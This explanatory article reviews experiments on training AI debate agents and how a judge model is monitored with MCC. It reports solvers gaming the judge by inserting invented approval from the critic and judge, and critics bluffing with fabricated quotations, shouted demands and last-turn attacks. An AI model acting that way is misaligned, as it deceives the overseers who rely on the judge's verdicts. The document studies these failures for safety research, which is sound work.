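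MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. A fall in MCC during training suggests that the agents are exploiting the judge.

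The table shows three invented judges, each reading the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Solver's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Exploited by the solver | 69 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Exploited by the critic | 7 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.11 |

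The second judge accepts almost every answer, but it is right 72 percent of the time because most of the answers are correct. Its low MCC shows the problem much more clearly than its accuracy does. The third judge, which the critic has persuaded to reject nearly every answer, also has a low MCC.

### A small gain and a stable plateau

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
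| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with the judge alone peaked 4.7 points below training with true answers. Adding a critic recovered part of that gap:

gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

This 45 percent is a ratio of two small differences, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that figure were one point higher or lower, the share of the gap recovered would be 37 or 57 percent, respectively.

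The two-point gain is also less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Judging by their published intervals, the gain would no longer be statistically significant if the true standard error were about 1.5 times their estimate, which is within the range Miller found for grouped questions.

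The stability of the results matters more. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without the true answers sees only the reward and can't tell when to stop training, so only someone who can already check the answers can get the 72.6 percent.

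Some of this stability may come from slower training. In the debate runs, the software made adjustments a quarter as large, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic but with the smaller adjustments would show how much slower training matters.

The solver without a critic learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. It did this about 90 percent of the time when training was 30 percent complete, and almost always by 60 percent. In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. It answered 128 and surrounded its solution with invented approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted it.

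The right answer is 704. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, but the secretary might already have typed it or might receive it later in the afternoon. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not show the same behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

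### Why the critic needed a word limit

These benefits depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without it, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a post about the work by Kenton and colleagues. The critic also had the advantage of writing second, so it could adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver had to prepare for any attack.

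The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, but did not limit the original solution or the private reasoning. The penalty for exceeding a limit has to be larger than the reward the critic can gain from the extra words. If thirty extra words change one vote in the critic's favor, it gains 0.125, so a penalty below about 0.004 per word would not deter it.

The limit restored the balance but did not make the critic honest. With 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game. Some critiques used capital letters and told the judge that it must reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Others complained about harmless ambiguities in a problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. These complaints occasionally won votes but rarely a majority.

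Even a short critique can help a judge catch an error. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that one of its variables could never take. The critic pointed out the error, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

Kenton and colleagues did not measure how much useful detail the word limits cut. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, so raising the limit from 50 to 150 words brought no visible benefit on these problems, though other tasks may need more words. A developer could start at 100 words and raise the limit only while the judge's MCC holds steady.

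Other rules did not help. One run made the solver write numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting took capacity away from the mathematics. The solver also exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

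### When a rebuttal helped

Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference for prompted agents. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from rebuttals in preliminary training runs with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself.

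Under this judge, MCC and accuracy were both higher with a critique than without one, and higher still when the solver rebutted the critique. The rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing the solver's accuracy close to what it reached under the standard judge with one critique.

One likely reason is that the critic had learned to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In one debate, it told the judge to look carefully at a derivative but named no error. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

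The rebuttals also developed faults, including overusing capital letters and making accusations against the critic. A developer could remove one kind of bluff more directly by having software check every quotation from the solution, as in the evidence rules for prompted agents.

### Experiments with different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a concurrent experiment, in which debate training also raised the solver's accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The agents ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B and also solved competition mathematics problems. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, and a weaker judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version with a rebuttal, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

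Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this led the other team to cut the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (very roughly 575 words) to leave room for improvement. With so little reasoning, the critic may have found bluffing easier than identifying real errors.

Two other differences seem important. The critic's visible messages could be just as long, nearly four times the longest limit in the Gemini experiment. The critic spoke last in every version, whereas the Gemini solver spoke last whenever there was a rebuttal. Nobody has varied these features separately. The results are also more similar than they first appear, because the Gemini critic dominated the game too when it had no word limit.

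A cheaper experiment raises the question of whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged the resulting debates. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a solver drew n solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), then:

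chance of submitting the solution ranked k = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The judge's favourite among 50 solutions has a 2 percent chance of being drawn in a single draw and an 18 percent chance of being drawn at least once in ten. The same calculation can favour the most damaging critiques.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy even as the solver won more often. Adding a prompted critic prevented the drop, but selecting more damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

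Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results probably differ because selection can only pick from what a model already writes, while reinforcement learning can build up a rare trick and carry it from one question to the next. When they trained on a fifth of their problems, the solver's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. A trained solver may likewise learn what a fixed critic misses.

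Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. Its main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques.

One of its examples shows that selecting for a judge's approval can reward a false argument. A program calculated how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a walk starting at the centre of a tree with two one-step branches, the program gave 6. A critic completely convinced the judge that this was wrong by claiming that the right value was 4. The right value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. The judge's verdict was therefore correct, although the critic's calculation was false.

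### What the first successful experiment measured

These experiments follow *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), which was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model defended assigned answers to questions about a story that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had not read. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

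Rebuttal contributed little to judges' accuracy. They were right 77 percent of the time after debates and 75 percent after reading two opposing arguments written independently. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent helps mainly by letting the judge compare two sides and by making crude tricks less rewarding during training.

They also tested the trained agents on a judge that wasn't used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one judge. This check doesn't need an answer key, so a developer could use it for contested questions, but it would miss any weakness that both judges share, such as a preference for long messages.

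### Questions without a checkable answer

None of these results shows how training would affect agents discussing greenways. Questions about greenways have no right answer, so nobody can calculate the judge's MCC or the solver's accuracy. In mathematics, a judge can also redo a calculation when it doubts both sides. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on subjective questions.

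Kenton and colleagues' standard of success may not suit a public discussion either. They use only the solver's first message after training, so they accept that the critic may lie during training. In the greenways discussion, every message is part of the result, so a conservationist agent that bluffed would spoil the discussion even if its bluffs taught the farmer agent to write better proposals.

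The critic's reward could also teach the solver to make recommendations too vague to attack, such as "consult widely before deciding". Nearly every policy proposal has some real drawback, so a critic can usually find a fair reason for the judge to reject it.

Noise in the judge's verdicts is another concern. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* averages eight votes to reduce it, but averaging can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds that even slightly unreliable feedback can disproportionately damage what agents learn. It also finds that having debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate. Developers have hardly tried cooperation in training.

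Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for true answers. For greenways, a developer could reuse the factual questions that test the rules and the judge, such as the one about fencing. The developer would hide the answers from the agents and the judge, and stop training if the judge's MCC on these questions began to fall. This would detect a judge that had started to accept false claims about fencing, but not one that had begun favouring the walkers over the farmer.
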